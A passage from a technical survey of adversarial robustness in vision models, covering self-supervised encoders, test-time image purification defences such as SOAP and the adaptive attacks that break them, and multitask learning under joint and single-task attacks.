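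The results for object detection are mixed. When the backbone was frozen and the task was to find people in photographs, four self-supervised models scored higher than the supervised one and three scored lower. On COCO, a larger dataset with many kinds of object, all seven scored higher, with 12.8 to 18.8 against 12.3. Çağatan and colleagues suggest that the parts added for segmentation and detection affect robustness more than the backbone does.

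### Results at the standard budgets

These differences are little use to a developer if every encoder fails at 4/255 or 8/255. The table shows results for networks without adversarial training, at larger budgets than most of those above. EMP-SSL trains on many small patches of each image and, in this test, averages the features of 64 patches before classifying.

| Source | Self-supervised network | Dataset | Attack | Budget | Accuracy (%) | Supervised network (%) |
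|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | SimCLR, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 8/255 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ghofrani and Jamshidi | SimCLR, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 20-step PGD | 4/255 | 0.13 | – |
| Ghofrani and Jamshidi | SimCLR, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 20-step PGD | 8/255 | 0.00 | – |
| Ghofrani and Jamshidi | EMP-SSL, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 20-step PGD | 8/255 | 0.03 | – |
| Gupta and colleagues | BYOL, ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 40-step PGD | 1/255 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
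| Gupta and colleagues | DINO, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 40-step PGD | 1/255 | 14.1 | 27.5 |
| Rando and colleagues | DINO, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | PGD | about 8/255 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

No ordinary encoder in these studies keeps useful accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Çağatan and colleagues tested eight ImageNet encoders with linear classifiers on CIFAR-10, and 40-step PGD reduced their accuracy to at most 0.03% even at 1/255. By comparison, one-step adversarial training reaches 43.21% at 8/255.

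For ImageNet, results at smaller and larger budgets are enough to compare self-supervised encoders with adversarial training at 4/255. Accuracy at 4/255 cannot exceed accuracy at 1/255, because a larger budget only helps the attacker. The best self-supervised encoder at 1/255 is DINO's ViT-B/16, with 14.1% in the table and 8.4% in Çağatan and colleagues' test of the same model. Its accuracy at 4/255 is therefore at most about 8%, and probably close to zero, given the 0.0% at about 8/255. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 on RobustBench keeps 34.96% at 4/255.

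Most of these results come from frozen backbones. Fine-tuning is unlikely to change them much, because it uses the same label loss as supervised training, which also leaves accuracy under attack at or near zero. A better head on a frozen backbone does not solve the problem either. Rando and colleagues adversarially trained only the head of a DINO classifier, using a head with three hidden layers and a simplified nine-class version of ImageNet. This worked for very small perturbations but failed for larger ones. At about 8/255, the attack moved the features of different classes into a region where the head could no longer separate them.

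### Newer public encoders

DINOv2 is a larger successor to DINO that combines self-distillation with masked prediction and is trained on 142 million selected images. According to *Beyond Classification* (2025), its small version copes well with blur, JPEG compression and greyscale conversion, but plain PGD attacks ruin its performance on every measure. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) describes DINOv2 as "extremely vulnerable" even to attackers who do not know what task the encoder will be used for.

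Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, show how such an attack works. The attacker has the public encoder $f$ but not the classifier that someone has built on it. Fifty steps of PGD look for a perturbation δ, within 8/255, that makes this similarity as low as possible:

$$\cos\left(f(x+\delta) - \mu,\; f(x) - \mu\right)$$

Here μ is the average feature vector over many images. Some encoders give all images features that point in roughly the same direction, so without subtracting μ, their similarity would stay high whatever the attacker did. The attack resembles the feature matching described earlier, except that it moves the features away from the original instead of towards a chosen target.

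Pulfer and colleagues studied 18 public encoders, including DINOv2, three sizes of masked autoencoder, and I-JEPA, which predicts the features of hidden image regions. They report that the attack carries over to several tasks, datasets and model sizes. They use "robustness" only for resistance to ordinary damage, and "security" for resistance to attackers. In their terms, a classifier on a frozen DINOv2 backbone is robust but not secure. A developer who reads only that such an encoder is robust could easily conclude, wrongly, that it resists attackers.

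A public encoder also makes transfer attacks easier. Rando and colleagues computed perturbations on a small DINO transformer and applied them to a larger one, whose accuracy fell to 12.5%. A supervised transformer of that larger size kept 41.1% accuracy on the same images. Hiding the fine-tuned model therefore gives little protection if the attacker can download a closely related one.

Researchers have responded by adding defences to these encoders. *Robustness Tokens* adds ten learned inputs to DINOv2 and trains them on adversarial examples made from 1,600 images, which is a small form of adversarial training. *Dithering Defense* (2026) instead alters each image before it reaches the encoder, rounding colours to a few levels and spreading the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels. Because of the rounding, a fair test of this defence needs BPDA or a similar method. The defence is intended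 for systems such as PaliGemma, which answers questions about images and contains a frozen SigLIP encoder, because adversarially training that encoder would require retraining the whole system.

CLIP and SigLIP learn by matching images with their captions, and their standard training does not include adversarial examples. The standard training of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, does not include them either. Better clean accuracy and more training data are not reasons to expect these encoders to resist attack, and a developer should assume they are vulnerable until tests with strong attacks show otherwise.

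### What "robust pretraining" adds

Some papers do report large gains from self-supervised pretraining, but their methods put adversarial examples into it. Chen and colleagues (2020) used attacks in both stages, training on adversarial versions of self-supervised tasks and then fine-tuning adversarially. Adversarial contrastive learning (ACL) and a similar method, RoCL, need no labels for the attack, because they look for the perturbation that most increases the contrastive loss and then train the encoder on the result. In Gupta and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, RoCL kept 40.8% accuracy and ACL 39.8% under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 0.0% for ordinary contrastive pretraining. The second stage also matters. Ghofrani and Jamshidi's adversarially pretrained SimCLR encoder kept 1.97% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 with an ordinary linear classifier, and 16.81% when they also trained the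 classifier on adversarial examples. These methods need no labels during pretraining, but they still run the attack inside the training loop and so keep most of the computation it adds.

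## Using the self-supervised loss to repair inputs at test time

Joint training and pretraining do not make a classifier robust by themselves, but a defender can also use a self-supervised loss after training. An attack on the label head usually disturbs the shared features enough to raise the self-supervised loss too. That loss needs no label, so the defender can compute it for any test image and alter the image until the loss falls. If this repairs the features, the label head should classify the image correctly again. Researchers call this adversarial purification.

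### How SOAP repairs an image

Shi and colleagues named their version Self-supervised Online Adversarial Purification, or SOAP. They train the network jointly on labels and a self-supervised task, without adversarial examples. At test time the weights stay fixed, and SOAP runs PGD in reverse. The attacker changes the image to raise the label loss, and SOAP changes it again to lower the self-supervised loss:

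$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi\left(\delta^t - \gamma \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L_{\text{aux}}(x_{\text{adv}} + \delta^t)\right)\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is the repair, which starts at zero. On CIFAR-10, SOAP takes five steps of size γ = 4/255. The projection Π stops the repair from changing any colour value by more than a set limit. The network then classifies the repaired image.

SOAP can't undo the attack if the limit is too small, and the defender doesn't know the attacker's budget, so SOAP tries several limits on each image and keeps the smallest one that minimises the self-supervised loss. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the loss stopped falling at a limit slightly above the attacker's budget. The repair leaves some noise behind, which the network tolerates because it was trained on noisy images.

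A suitable self-supervised task must be sensitive to the attack, depend on every pixel and be quick to compute. Rotation prediction does not suit handwritten digits, since a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. On CIFAR-10, the usual cross-entropy loss for rotation prediction made SOAP set the limits on the repair too low, so Shi and colleagues used squared error instead at test time. For label consistency, they compare the classifier's scores for the whole image with its scores for a flipped and cropped copy. Using the whole image as one view ensures that the repair can reach every pixel.

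### Results against attacks that ignore the repair

Shi and colleagues used four attacks on CIFAR-10. FGSM and 20-step PGD had a budget of 8/255. The Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, had an ℓ2 budget of 2. All four targeted the label loss and did not account for the repair step. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and only the rows marked "adversarial training" used adversarial examples in training.

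| Network and defence | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, rotation repair | 71.97 | 35.80 | 38.53 | 68.22 | 68.44 |
| ResNet-18, label-consistency repair | 84.07 | 51.02 | 51.42 | 73.95 | 74.79 |
| ResNet-18, PGD adversarial training | 74.23 | 47.43 | 42.11 | 3.14 | 25.84 |
| WideResNet-28-10, rotation repair | 90.94 | 51.11 | 51.90 | 83.03 | 82.50 |
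| WideResNet-28-10, label-consistency repair | 91.89 | 64.83 | 53.58 | 80.33 | 60.56 |
| WideResNet-28-10, PGD adversarial training | 85.92 | 51.58 | 41.50 | 2.06 | 24.08 |

With label consistency, SOAP beats adversarial training by 9 to 12 points under PGD and has higher clean accuracy. The ResNet-18 baseline is weak, partly because the network is much narrower than the standard one, with 16 channels in its first layer instead of 64.

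Another warning sign in the table is that one step of FGSM does more damage than 20 steps of PGD to three of the four repaired networks. The high scores under Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool are probably misleading too. Both attacks search for small perturbations, so their images tend to lie just across the decision boundary, where almost any further change may restore the right label.

Shi and colleagues tried an attack that maximises $L_{\text{CE}} - \beta L_{\text{aux}}$, so that the attacked image fools the label head while its self-supervised loss stays low. Increasing β did not help the attacker, since accuracy after repair stayed about the same for rotation prediction and rose for the other two tasks. But this attack never runs the repair, so it doesn't account for how the network will label the repaired image.

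### Repair with a contrastive loss

In *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021) add a repair step to an already trained classifier. They train a small two-layer network on the classifier's features with a contrastive loss, using only clean images. At test time, they take 40 gradient steps to lower this loss, changing the image by up to 16/255, twice the attacker's budget.

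The classifiers in their main experiments were all adversarially trained, so the results can show only whether repair adds to adversarial training. The best classifier had 60.22% accuracy under AutoAttack without repair. With repair, its accuracy was 67.79% under AutoAttack, and its lowest score was 63.83%, under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Mao and colleagues attacked the classifier alone and then repaired the resulting images. AutoAttack seems weaker here because it returns the original image whenever it fails, so most of the "attacked" images were clean.

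In one supplementary experiment, repair raised the accuracy of a classifier without adversarial training from 0% to 34.4%. When Ma and colleagues repeated this test on a similar network, repair raised accuracy only to 16.01% under 50-step PGD and lowered clean accuracy from 92.28% to 74.94%. Neither test appears to have used an attack that accounts for the repair.

Mao and colleagues argue that such an attacker is in a "lose-lose situation", because keeping the self-supervised loss low uses part of the perturbation budget. They tested this with a combined loss like the one Shi and colleagues used. On one adversarially trained ResNet-18, accuracy was 54.59% under an attack that didn't account for the repair. With a weight of 4 on the self-supervised loss, the repair no longer helped, but the attack was weaker and accuracy was 60.81%. They concluded that the attacker does best to ignore the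 repair, and used such attacks in their other experiments.

### Why an attacker can satisfy both losses

The trade-off is real, but it can be small. Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the label loss and $g_s$ the gradient of the self-supervised loss. For an attacker with a small ℓ2 budget, the best direction that leaves the self-supervised loss unchanged is $g_c$ with its component along $g_s$ removed. If $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, the attack keeps a share

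$$\sqrt{1 - c^2}$$

of the rise in label loss that it would otherwise achieve. Even with a cosine of 0.5, that is 87%. An image has thousands of pixel values, and the self-supervised loss rules out only one direction. This is a first-order argument, so larger perturbations may face a steeper trade-off.

The self-supervised loss can also be low when the classifier is consistently wrong. If a perturbed image of a cat and its flipped copy get the same class scores, with "truck" the highest, the label-consistency loss is zero and the repair has no gradient to follow. A rotation head has the same weakness, because it can predict the image's rotation correctly even when the classifier gets the class wrong.

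An attack succeeds if the network mislabels the *repaired* image, even if the self-supervised loss is high. A white-box attacker can run the repair to check this, but getting a useful gradient through it is difficult. SOAP uses only the sign of the self-supervised loss's gradient, and the derivative of the sign is zero almost everywhere. Differentiation therefore treats the repair as a fixed offset, although a tiny change to the image can reverse many of the signs. An attack on SOAP needs an approximation that accounts for these reversals.

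### The 2022 re-evaluation

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, attacked nine defences that run an iterative computation, usually an optimisation, for each test image. The nine included SOAP with label consistency, the contrastive repair, and Adaptive Denoising Purification (ADP), in which a separate network trained to remove noise repairs the image. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the last column compares inference time with that of the classifier alone.

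| Defence | Classifier adversarially trained? | Classifier alone | With repair, as first reported | With repair, adaptive attack | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOAP, ResNet-18 | no | 0.0% | 51.02% | 3.7% | 518× |
| Contrastive repair | yes | 59.4% | 63.83% | 58.4% | 407× |
| ADP | no | 0.0% | 69.71% | 33.7% | 176× |

Croce and colleagues attacked SOAP using APGD with BPDA. They averaged the classifier's gradients over the images SOAP produces during the repair, rather than using only the gradient at the fully repaired image, as the simplest version would. This pushes all of those images towards a wrong label. After 1,000 steps, the attack had removed almost all of SOAP's apparent robustness.

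Croce and colleagues tested the contrastive repair using BPDA combined with EoT over 16 runs, and concluded that it makes the classifier weaker. The one-point difference could be chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. Mao and colleagues' code takes the comparison images for the contrastive loss from the same batch as the attacked image, so the attacker could alter those too. Croce and colleagues also had to reduce the batch from 512 images to 50. When they rewrote the defence to hide the comparison images from the attacker, it gave no improvement even against attacks computed on the classifier alone.

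ADP kept more accuracy than the other defences without adversarial training. Its original evaluation used BPDA, which approximates the gradient, although every step of the repair is differentiable. Ten steps of APGD with the true gradient, averaged over 200 runs, halved its reported accuracy to 33.7%. This is already below what one-step adversarial training achieves, and more steps might lower it further.

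Five of the nine defences started from an adversarially robust classifier, and none of the five improved on it. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) later retested three of the nine, but not SOAP or the contrastive repair, and also found no significant gain in worst-case accuracy.

The added computation at inference also weakens the case for repair as a less compute-intensive alternative to adversarial training. Shi and colleagues call SOAP's extra computation at test time "practically negligible per sample". But in Croce and colleagues' set-up, SOAP takes five steps for each of eleven limits, on two views each time, for a total of 110 forward and backward passes before the final classification. By Bartoldson and colleagues' count, 100 epochs of ten-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10 take about 120 million more forward passes than ordinary training. At 518 times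 the computation of normal inference, SOAP would use the equivalent of those extra passes after roughly 230,000 predictions.

### Adding noise and then removing it

You, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Pretrained Features*, avoid the long optimisation. They pretrain a vision transformer to remove random noise from images, a task they call noisy image modelling. They keep the decoder, the part that reconstructs the image, which developers usually discard after pretraining. At test time they add heavy noise to the input, remove it with the pretrained network, and classify the result with a second network fine-tuned on images cleaned the same way.

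The table shows their ImageNet results at 4/255. In it, σ is the standard deviation of the added noise on a 0–255 colour scale, and MAE is the masked autoencoder described earlier. Only the last row involves adversarial training.

| Pretraining | Defence | Clean (%) | 10-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | none | 83.05 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| MAE | hide 75% of the image and fill it in | 44.96 | 11.58 | 2.58 |
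| Noise removal | none | 82.58 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Noise removal | add and remove noise, σ = 70 | 78.68 | 34.61 | 23.24 |
| Noise removal | add and remove noise, σ = 140 | 70.69 | 39.82 | 33.70 |
| MAE | adversarial training | 69.67 | 39.65 | 34.56 |

Pretraining on noise removal gives no protection against AutoAttack unless the network also cleans its inputs. With σ = 140, the defence roughly matches adversarial training of similar duration. A developer can change σ without retraining. You and your colleagues acknowledge that newer adversarially trained transformers do better.

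They explain the result by saying that the noise drowns out the perturbation because it is 35 times as large. That ratio holds for each colour value, but an attack coordinates its changes across the whole image. At the usual resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, an image has 150,528 colour values, so a perturbation that changes each one by 4 has an ℓ2 length of $4\sqrt{150528}$, or about 1,550. The noise along that direction has a standard deviation of only 140. For a linear classifier with equal-sized weights, the attack would still shift the output by 11 times the standard deviation caused by the noise. Any real protection must therefore come from how the denoiser and classifier treat the perturbation.

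These are the best figures in this section for a model without adversarial training, but they should be tested against a stronger attack. You and colleagues used the "rand" version of AutoAttack, which has no gradient-free attack, and with this much noise its 20 gradients per step may be too few. At σ = 70, switching from ten-step PGD to AutoAttack lowered the result by 11 points, so the PGD result was clearly too high. The method is newer than Croce and colleagues' study, so it was not among the nine defences they attacked.

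### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Ma and colleagues (2025) tried to strengthen SOAP with a method called REAL. Networks are often very confident when they mislabel adversarial examples, so REAL first changes the image to make the network less certain, then changes it again to make it more certain. Both stages also lower the self-supervised loss, and REAL repeats them up to five times. Repairing one CIFAR-10 image takes 3.03 seconds, compared with 0.69 for SOAP.

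They repeated Croce and colleagues' attack on SOAP with label consistency. REAL raised accuracy from 3.6% to 18.7% on ResNet-18 and from 11.3% to 20.5% on WideResNet-28-10. However, their table also lists 17.2% accuracy for the undefended WideResNet under this attack, although ordinary PGD reduces it to 0.00%. Either the attack was too weak or they computed the adversarial images for a different model. They attribute the gain partly to the attacker's difficulty in finding the gradient direction, which describes gradient masking.

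The attack was also designed for SOAP, not REAL. *Keep It Real* (2025), which studies defences that clean images by compressing them, criticises an earlier paper for testing an improved defence only with the attack that broke its predecessor. Ma and colleagues' results for ADP illustrate the risk. They report 83.93% accuracy on a WideResNet under 20-step PGD, where Croce and colleagues' attack left 33.7%. Adding REAL raises the figure to 92.44%, almost equal to the clean accuracy of 92.57%, which suggests the attack barely affected the full model.

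Some newer work develops adaptive attacks alongside the defence. *ATAC* (2025) corrects CLIP's features when altered copies of an image suggest an attack. One of its adaptive attacks is designed to trigger the correction and maximise the loss of the whole system. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) repair images with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. They report better robustness than earlier diffusion-based repairs under adaptive ℓ∞ attacks, and found that attacks which don't differentiate correctly through the repair loop can severely overstate robustness. A repair step that subtracts γ times the gradient of the repair loss from the image has derivative $I - \gamma H$, where $H$ contains the loss's second derivatives. Attack code that drops $H$ therefore follows the wrong gradient.

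Other purifiers are trained on adversarial examples, so they are not alternatives to adversarial training. Naseer, Khan and colleagues, in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, train a purifier with a self-supervised form of adversarial training. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) trains a masked autoencoder to clean adversarial images.

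## Training one network on several tasks at once

In multitask learning, a network has a shared backbone and a separate head for each task. A network for a self-driving car might label every pixel as road, person or vehicle (segmentation) and also estimate each pixel's distance (depth estimation). Some extra tasks need no labels. *Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation* (2020), for example, trains segmentation together with self-supervised depth estimation. The developer can discard the extra heads after training, so this approach avoids the delay that repairing images at test time adds to every prediction.

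An attacker may want to damage every task with one perturbation or only a chosen task. A joint attack maximises the weighted sum of the $M$ task losses, and a single-task attack maximises one loss and ignores the rest:

$$\text{joint:}\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \lambda_i L_i(x+\delta, y_i) \qquad\quad \text{single-task:}\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L_c(x+\delta, y_c)$$

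Mao and colleagues give two examples from driving in their 2020 multitask study. If an attack spoils either object classification or depth estimation, the car may still avoid an accident by relying on the other. But an attacker who changes the predicted colour of a traffic light may cause a crash even if every other output is right.

### Why the gradients cancel

Mao and colleagues' theorem concerns joint attacks. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of task $i$'s loss with respect to the image. Suppose all the gradients have the same mean squared length σ² and every pair has the same correlation ρ, so that the dot product of two gradients averages ρσ². If the joint loss is the plain average of the task losses, a small perturbation of ℓ2 length ε can raise it by about ε times the length of the average gradient. The mean squared length of that average is

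$$\mathbb{E}\left\|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} g_i\right\|^2 = \frac{M\sigma^2 + M(M-1)\rho\sigma^2}{M^2} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(M-1)\rho}{M}.$$

The first term in the numerator comes from multiplying each gradient by itself, and the second from the $M(M-1)$ products of different gradients. Taking the square root and dividing by σ gives the strength of the joint attack relative to an attack on a single task:

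$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(M-1)\rho}{M}}$$

| Number of tasks | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| no limit | 0 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

With four unrelated tasks, a joint attack raises each loss by about half as much as an attack on that task alone, so the attacker could make up the difference by doubling ε. At ρ = 0.5, raising ε by about 27% is enough. With $M$ tasks, the ratio of the joint attack's effect on each loss to that of a single-task attack is $\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/M}$, which never falls below $\sqrt{\rho}$, however many tasks the developer adds.

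Mao and colleagues also treat each pixel's label in a segmentation network as a separate task. In a trained network, the average gradient became shorter as they included more randomly chosen pixels in the loss. The decline gradually slowed because neighbouring pixels have correlated gradients. They use the shorter gradient to explain why segmentation networks are harder to attack than classifiers.

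### What the theorem assumes

The theorem uses a linear approximation of the loss around the original image, so it applies only to very small perturbations. A PGD attack may reach images where the tasks' gradients no longer cancel.

Mao and colleagues choose the ℓ2 norm "without loss of generality", but the result can differ under the ℓ∞ norm, which their own attacks use. Suppose that four tasks each depend on a different quarter of the image. Their gradients don't overlap, so ρ is zero, and an ℓ2 attacker must divide the budget between the quarters. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every pixel by the full ε, so each quarter gets the same perturbation as in a single-task attack. The average loss then rises as much as it would with one task, so the factor is 1 instead of the 0.50 under ℓ2.

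They also assume that each task's gradient averages to zero because training has converged. At convergence, the average gradient with respect to the weights is near zero, but the average gradient with respect to the pixels need not be. The assumption is unnecessary if ρ comes directly from the average dot product, as in the derivation above.

The assumption of equal gradient lengths is more important. If one task has a gradient of length 1 and an unrelated task has one of length 3, their average has length $\sqrt{1+9}/2$, or about 1.58, so adding the second task makes the joint loss easier to raise. Mao and colleagues found that adding depth estimation lengthened the joint gradient, which they attribute to the large range of depth values.

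Averaging the losses can also make a network look safer than it is. Suppose three heads are added to a single-task network, and each gives the same output whatever the input. Their gradients are zero, so the average gradient becomes a quarter as long, but the original task is as easy to attack as before. If the losses are summed instead, the joint gradient of $M$ unrelated tasks grows in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$.

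Finally, the theorem assumes that the attacker wants to raise the average loss. To first order, an attack on task $c$ alone raises that task's loss by $\varepsilon\|g_c\|$, which depends on neither $M$ nor ρ. Extra tasks can protect a single head only if training on them changes the backbone's features in a way that reduces $\|g_c\|$, and the theorem gives no reason to expect this.

Cancellation also predicts robustness poorly in practice. In *GAT*, Ghamizi and colleagues measured the angle between two tasks' gradients in many networks. For networks without adversarial training, the angle did not correlate with robust accuracy. A measure that combined the angle with the gradients' relative lengths correlated only moderately (−0.45).

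### Small gains on street scenes and indoor photographs

Mao and colleagues also tested single-task attacks. On Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, they trained a segmentation network with and without a second head that reconstructs the input image. The table gives segmentation scores out of 100, with attacks at ε = 4/255. The Houdini attack directly targets the segmentation score.

| Attack on segmentation | Segmentation only | With reconstruction | Segmentation only, adversarially trained |
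|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.58 | 49.61 | 41.95 |
| FGSM | 26.35 | 26.79 | – |
| 10-step PGD | 13.04 | 14.76 | – |
| 100-step PGD | 10.15 | 11.22 | – |
| Houdini, 100 steps | 5.04 | 6.24 | 17.05 |

The second task raises the score by 1.07 points under 100-step PGD and by 1.03 points on clean images, so the attack lowers the score by about 38.4 points with or without the second task. Adversarial training raises the score under the Houdini attack by 12 points, ten times as much as the reconstruction task does, but lowers the clean score by 6.6 points.

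In a network trained only for depth estimation, 100 steps of PGD raised the error from 1.80 to 10.8. Training on segmentation as well reduced the error under attack to 9.69. Adding reconstruction as a third task raised it back up to 10.41, although the extra tasks also had smaller weights in that network.

Gains were also small under joint attacks. With a larger network on Cityscapes, the segmentation score under attack rose from 15.75 for one task to 16.36 for three.

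The largest experiment used Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor photographs with labels for many tasks. Mao and colleagues paired each of 11 tasks with each of the others and attacked only the main task, using 50-step PGD at 4/255. In 90 of the 110 pairs, the main task did better under attack than when trained alone. The average relative improvement was 10.23%. For example, segmentation under attack scored 13.36 when trained alone and 19.32 when trained with depth estimation. The single-task network scored 43.19 on clean images.

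This result is weaker than it looks because, for every pair, the network was trained with two different weights on the extra task and only the version with higher robust accuracy was kept. If the extra task had no effect and all the differences were random, the better of two attempts would still beat a single baseline two thirds of the time, or in about 73 of 110 pairs. The actual count was higher, at 90, but part of the gain probably comes from this selection.

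The other concerns a variant of depth estimation called Euclidean depth, for which the single-task network's error is 0.00485 under attack and 0.00637 on clean images. An attack should not reduce the error, so either the attack failed or the two figures use different units. Without this task, 81 of 100 pairs improve, by an average of 9.0%.

Mao and colleagues also combined extra tasks with adversarial training, which raised the Houdini score from 17.05 to 19.45. As with rotation prediction, this gain is not evidence that extra tasks improve robustness on their own.

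### The replication with 935 models

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues repeated the study on a larger scale in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (2021). They trained 935 multitask models on 11 Taskonomy tasks, weighting the tasks equally. Their main attack was 25-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255, twice the limit in Mao and colleagues' Taskonomy tests.

Training on extra tasks improved robustness to ℓ2 attacks but did not reliably improve robustness to ℓ∞ attacks, whether the attacker targeted one task or all of them. The benefit was also unreliable at budgets above 4/255. With ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 backbones, 80% of the multitask models were more vulnerable than the corresponding single-task models to an attack on one task.

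The ℓ2 result may apply only to extremely small perturbations. Ghamizi and colleagues give a budget of 8/255 for both norms. If an attacker spreads an ℓ2 budget of 8/255 evenly over a 256 by 256 colour image, each colour value changes by less than a fiftieth of one 8-bit step. The theorem's linear approximation should be very accurate for changes that small. But an attack at the usual ℓ∞ budget can have an ℓ2 norm hundreds of times larger than that ℓ2 budget.

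Ghamizi and colleagues then replaced the equal task weights with weights that an earlier study had chosen for clean performance, and the models became much less vulnerable to PGD. For a depth head trained alongside segmentation, the attack raised the error by 574% with equal weights and 125% with the new ones. Under Auto-PGD, the automatic form of PGD in AutoAttack, the increases were 1,717% and 1,827%. The apparent benefit also vanished under an attack they designed, which adjusts the weight of each task's gradient at every step. They suspect that the new weights had masked the gradients.

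Switching from PGD to Auto-PGD can reverse a conclusion. Under PGD, edge detection was less vulnerable when trained with any one of four partner tasks than when trained alone, but under Auto-PGD it was more vulnerable with each of them. The next table shows the Auto-PGD results for five equally weighted tasks. Each number is the increase in error as a multiple of the clean error, so lower is better. Depth here is distance along the camera's axis, Euclidean depth is straight-line distance from the camera, and surface normals are the directions in which surfaces face.

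| Task under attack | Trained alone | With best partner | With worst partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 0.89 | 0.88 (surface normals) | 0.92 (edges) |
| Depth | 23.88 | 13.50 (Euclidean depth) | 24.98 (edges) |
| Euclidean depth | 20.15 | 15.08 (depth) | 26.00 (surface normals) |
| Surface normals | 19.02 | 12.99 (segmentation) | 17.76 (depth) |
| Edges | 81.77 | 135.4 (segmentation) | 171.8 (depth) |

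Adding a second task made the attacked task less vulnerable in only 9 of the 20 possible pairs, so a second task picked at random would help less than half the time.

### Marginal vulnerability and the choice of tasks

Ghamizi and colleagues argue that the number of tasks matters less than how vulnerable each one is. They define a task's marginal vulnerability as the change in the joint loss's vulnerability when the attacker adds that task to the set under attack. With equal weights and a small perturbation, they show that adding a task to $N$ others changes the vulnerability by at most

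$$\varepsilon\left(\mathbb{E}\|g_{N+1}\| + \max_{i \le N} \mathbb{E}\|g_i\|\right).$$

The bound depends on how vulnerable the new task and the weakest existing task are, and not on the number of tasks. It is always positive, though, so it can't identify a task that will help. The triangle inequality gives a more useful bound. If $\bar g_N$ is the average gradient of the first $N$ tasks, then

$$\|\bar g_{N+1}\| - \|\bar g_N\| \le \frac{\|g_{N+1}\| - \|\bar g_N\|}{N+1}.$$

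To first order, a new task can make the joint loss more vulnerable only if the task's gradient is longer than the current average gradient. This matches what Ghamizi and colleagues observed when they trained networks on five tasks and added the tasks to the attack one at a time. Vulnerability often rose, mostly when they added segmentation, and in some sequences it rose and fell.

Like the original theorem, marginal vulnerability describes joint attacks. The evidence for single-task attacks comes from the table of partners. Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that choosing less vulnerable partners is the only approach that still works against stronger attacks, and that every task has at least one helpful partner. The Auto-PGD results support this for three of the five tasks. Depth, Euclidean depth and surface normals gain between 25% and 43% from their best partners, but segmentation gains almost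 nothing and edge detection gets worse with every partner. Under attack, even the best depth model had an error 14.5 times its clean error.

Each of the two depth tasks worked best when paired with the other, although they are nearly the same task. A developer who chose the least related tasks because of the cancellation theorem would have missed this pairing.

Testing every combination of tasks requires a lot of training, so Ghamizi and colleagues looked for shortcuts. Vulnerability with a small ResNet-18 backbone predicted vulnerability with a ResNet-50, with a correlation of 0.94. Clean performance was an even stronger predictor, at 0.98, while stopping training after 50 of 150 epochs gave a correlation of only 0.55. The published p-values fit a sample of about 25 models, which suggests that the researchers pooled all five main tasks. Edge detection is far more vulnerable than segmentation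 in every model, and that difference alone would produce a high correlation. The shortcuts may therefore be much less reliable for the choice a developer needs to make, which is the best task to train alongside a given one.

### Why a plain joint attack can be too weak

A network can also appear to resist joint attacks because the attack is badly balanced across tasks. In *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied networks that perform segmentation, depth estimation and surface-normal prediction on indoor photographs from the NYUv2 dataset. When the researchers added up the task losses, the segmentation gradient dominated, and the joint attack behaved much like one on segmentation alone.

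Their remedy is to divide each task's gradient by its current loss:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{g_i}{L_i}$$

Dividing each task's gradient by its loss and adding the results gives the gradient of the sum of the logarithms of the losses, so the attack targets large percentage increases instead of large absolute ones. Suppose segmentation has a loss of 2 and a gradient of length 10, and depth has a loss of 0.1 and a gradient of length 1. Segmentation has ten times the influence of depth in a plain sum, but depth has twice the influence of segmentation after the division.

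On a network whose tasks shared the whole backbone, the plain PGD attack at 8/255 worsened performance by an average of 58.79% over the three tasks, and the balanced attack by 88.51%. An attack on depth alone produced an average of 105.74%, because a depth error can grow without limit, while a segmentation score can't fall below zero. The average can therefore be high even when the attack hardly affected one of the tasks, so an evaluator should also report the result for each task.

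Balancing an attack across tasks does not always make it stronger. On a fully shared network with five Taskonomy tasks, the plain-sum attack did more damage than the balanced one (231.08% against 196.07%). An evaluator should try both, as well as the single-task attacks.

These results also affect how to read Mao and colleagues' findings on joint attacks. Their attack maximised a sum of losses, so some tasks may have looked robust because the attack on them was weak. *From Dual Tracking to Clipping* (2026) reports that its multitask training methods make networks more robust on images with several handwritten digits. However, its test is a single FGSM step on the summed gradients, so the attack could be unbalanced across tasks and have too few steps.

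### How an attack spreads between tasks

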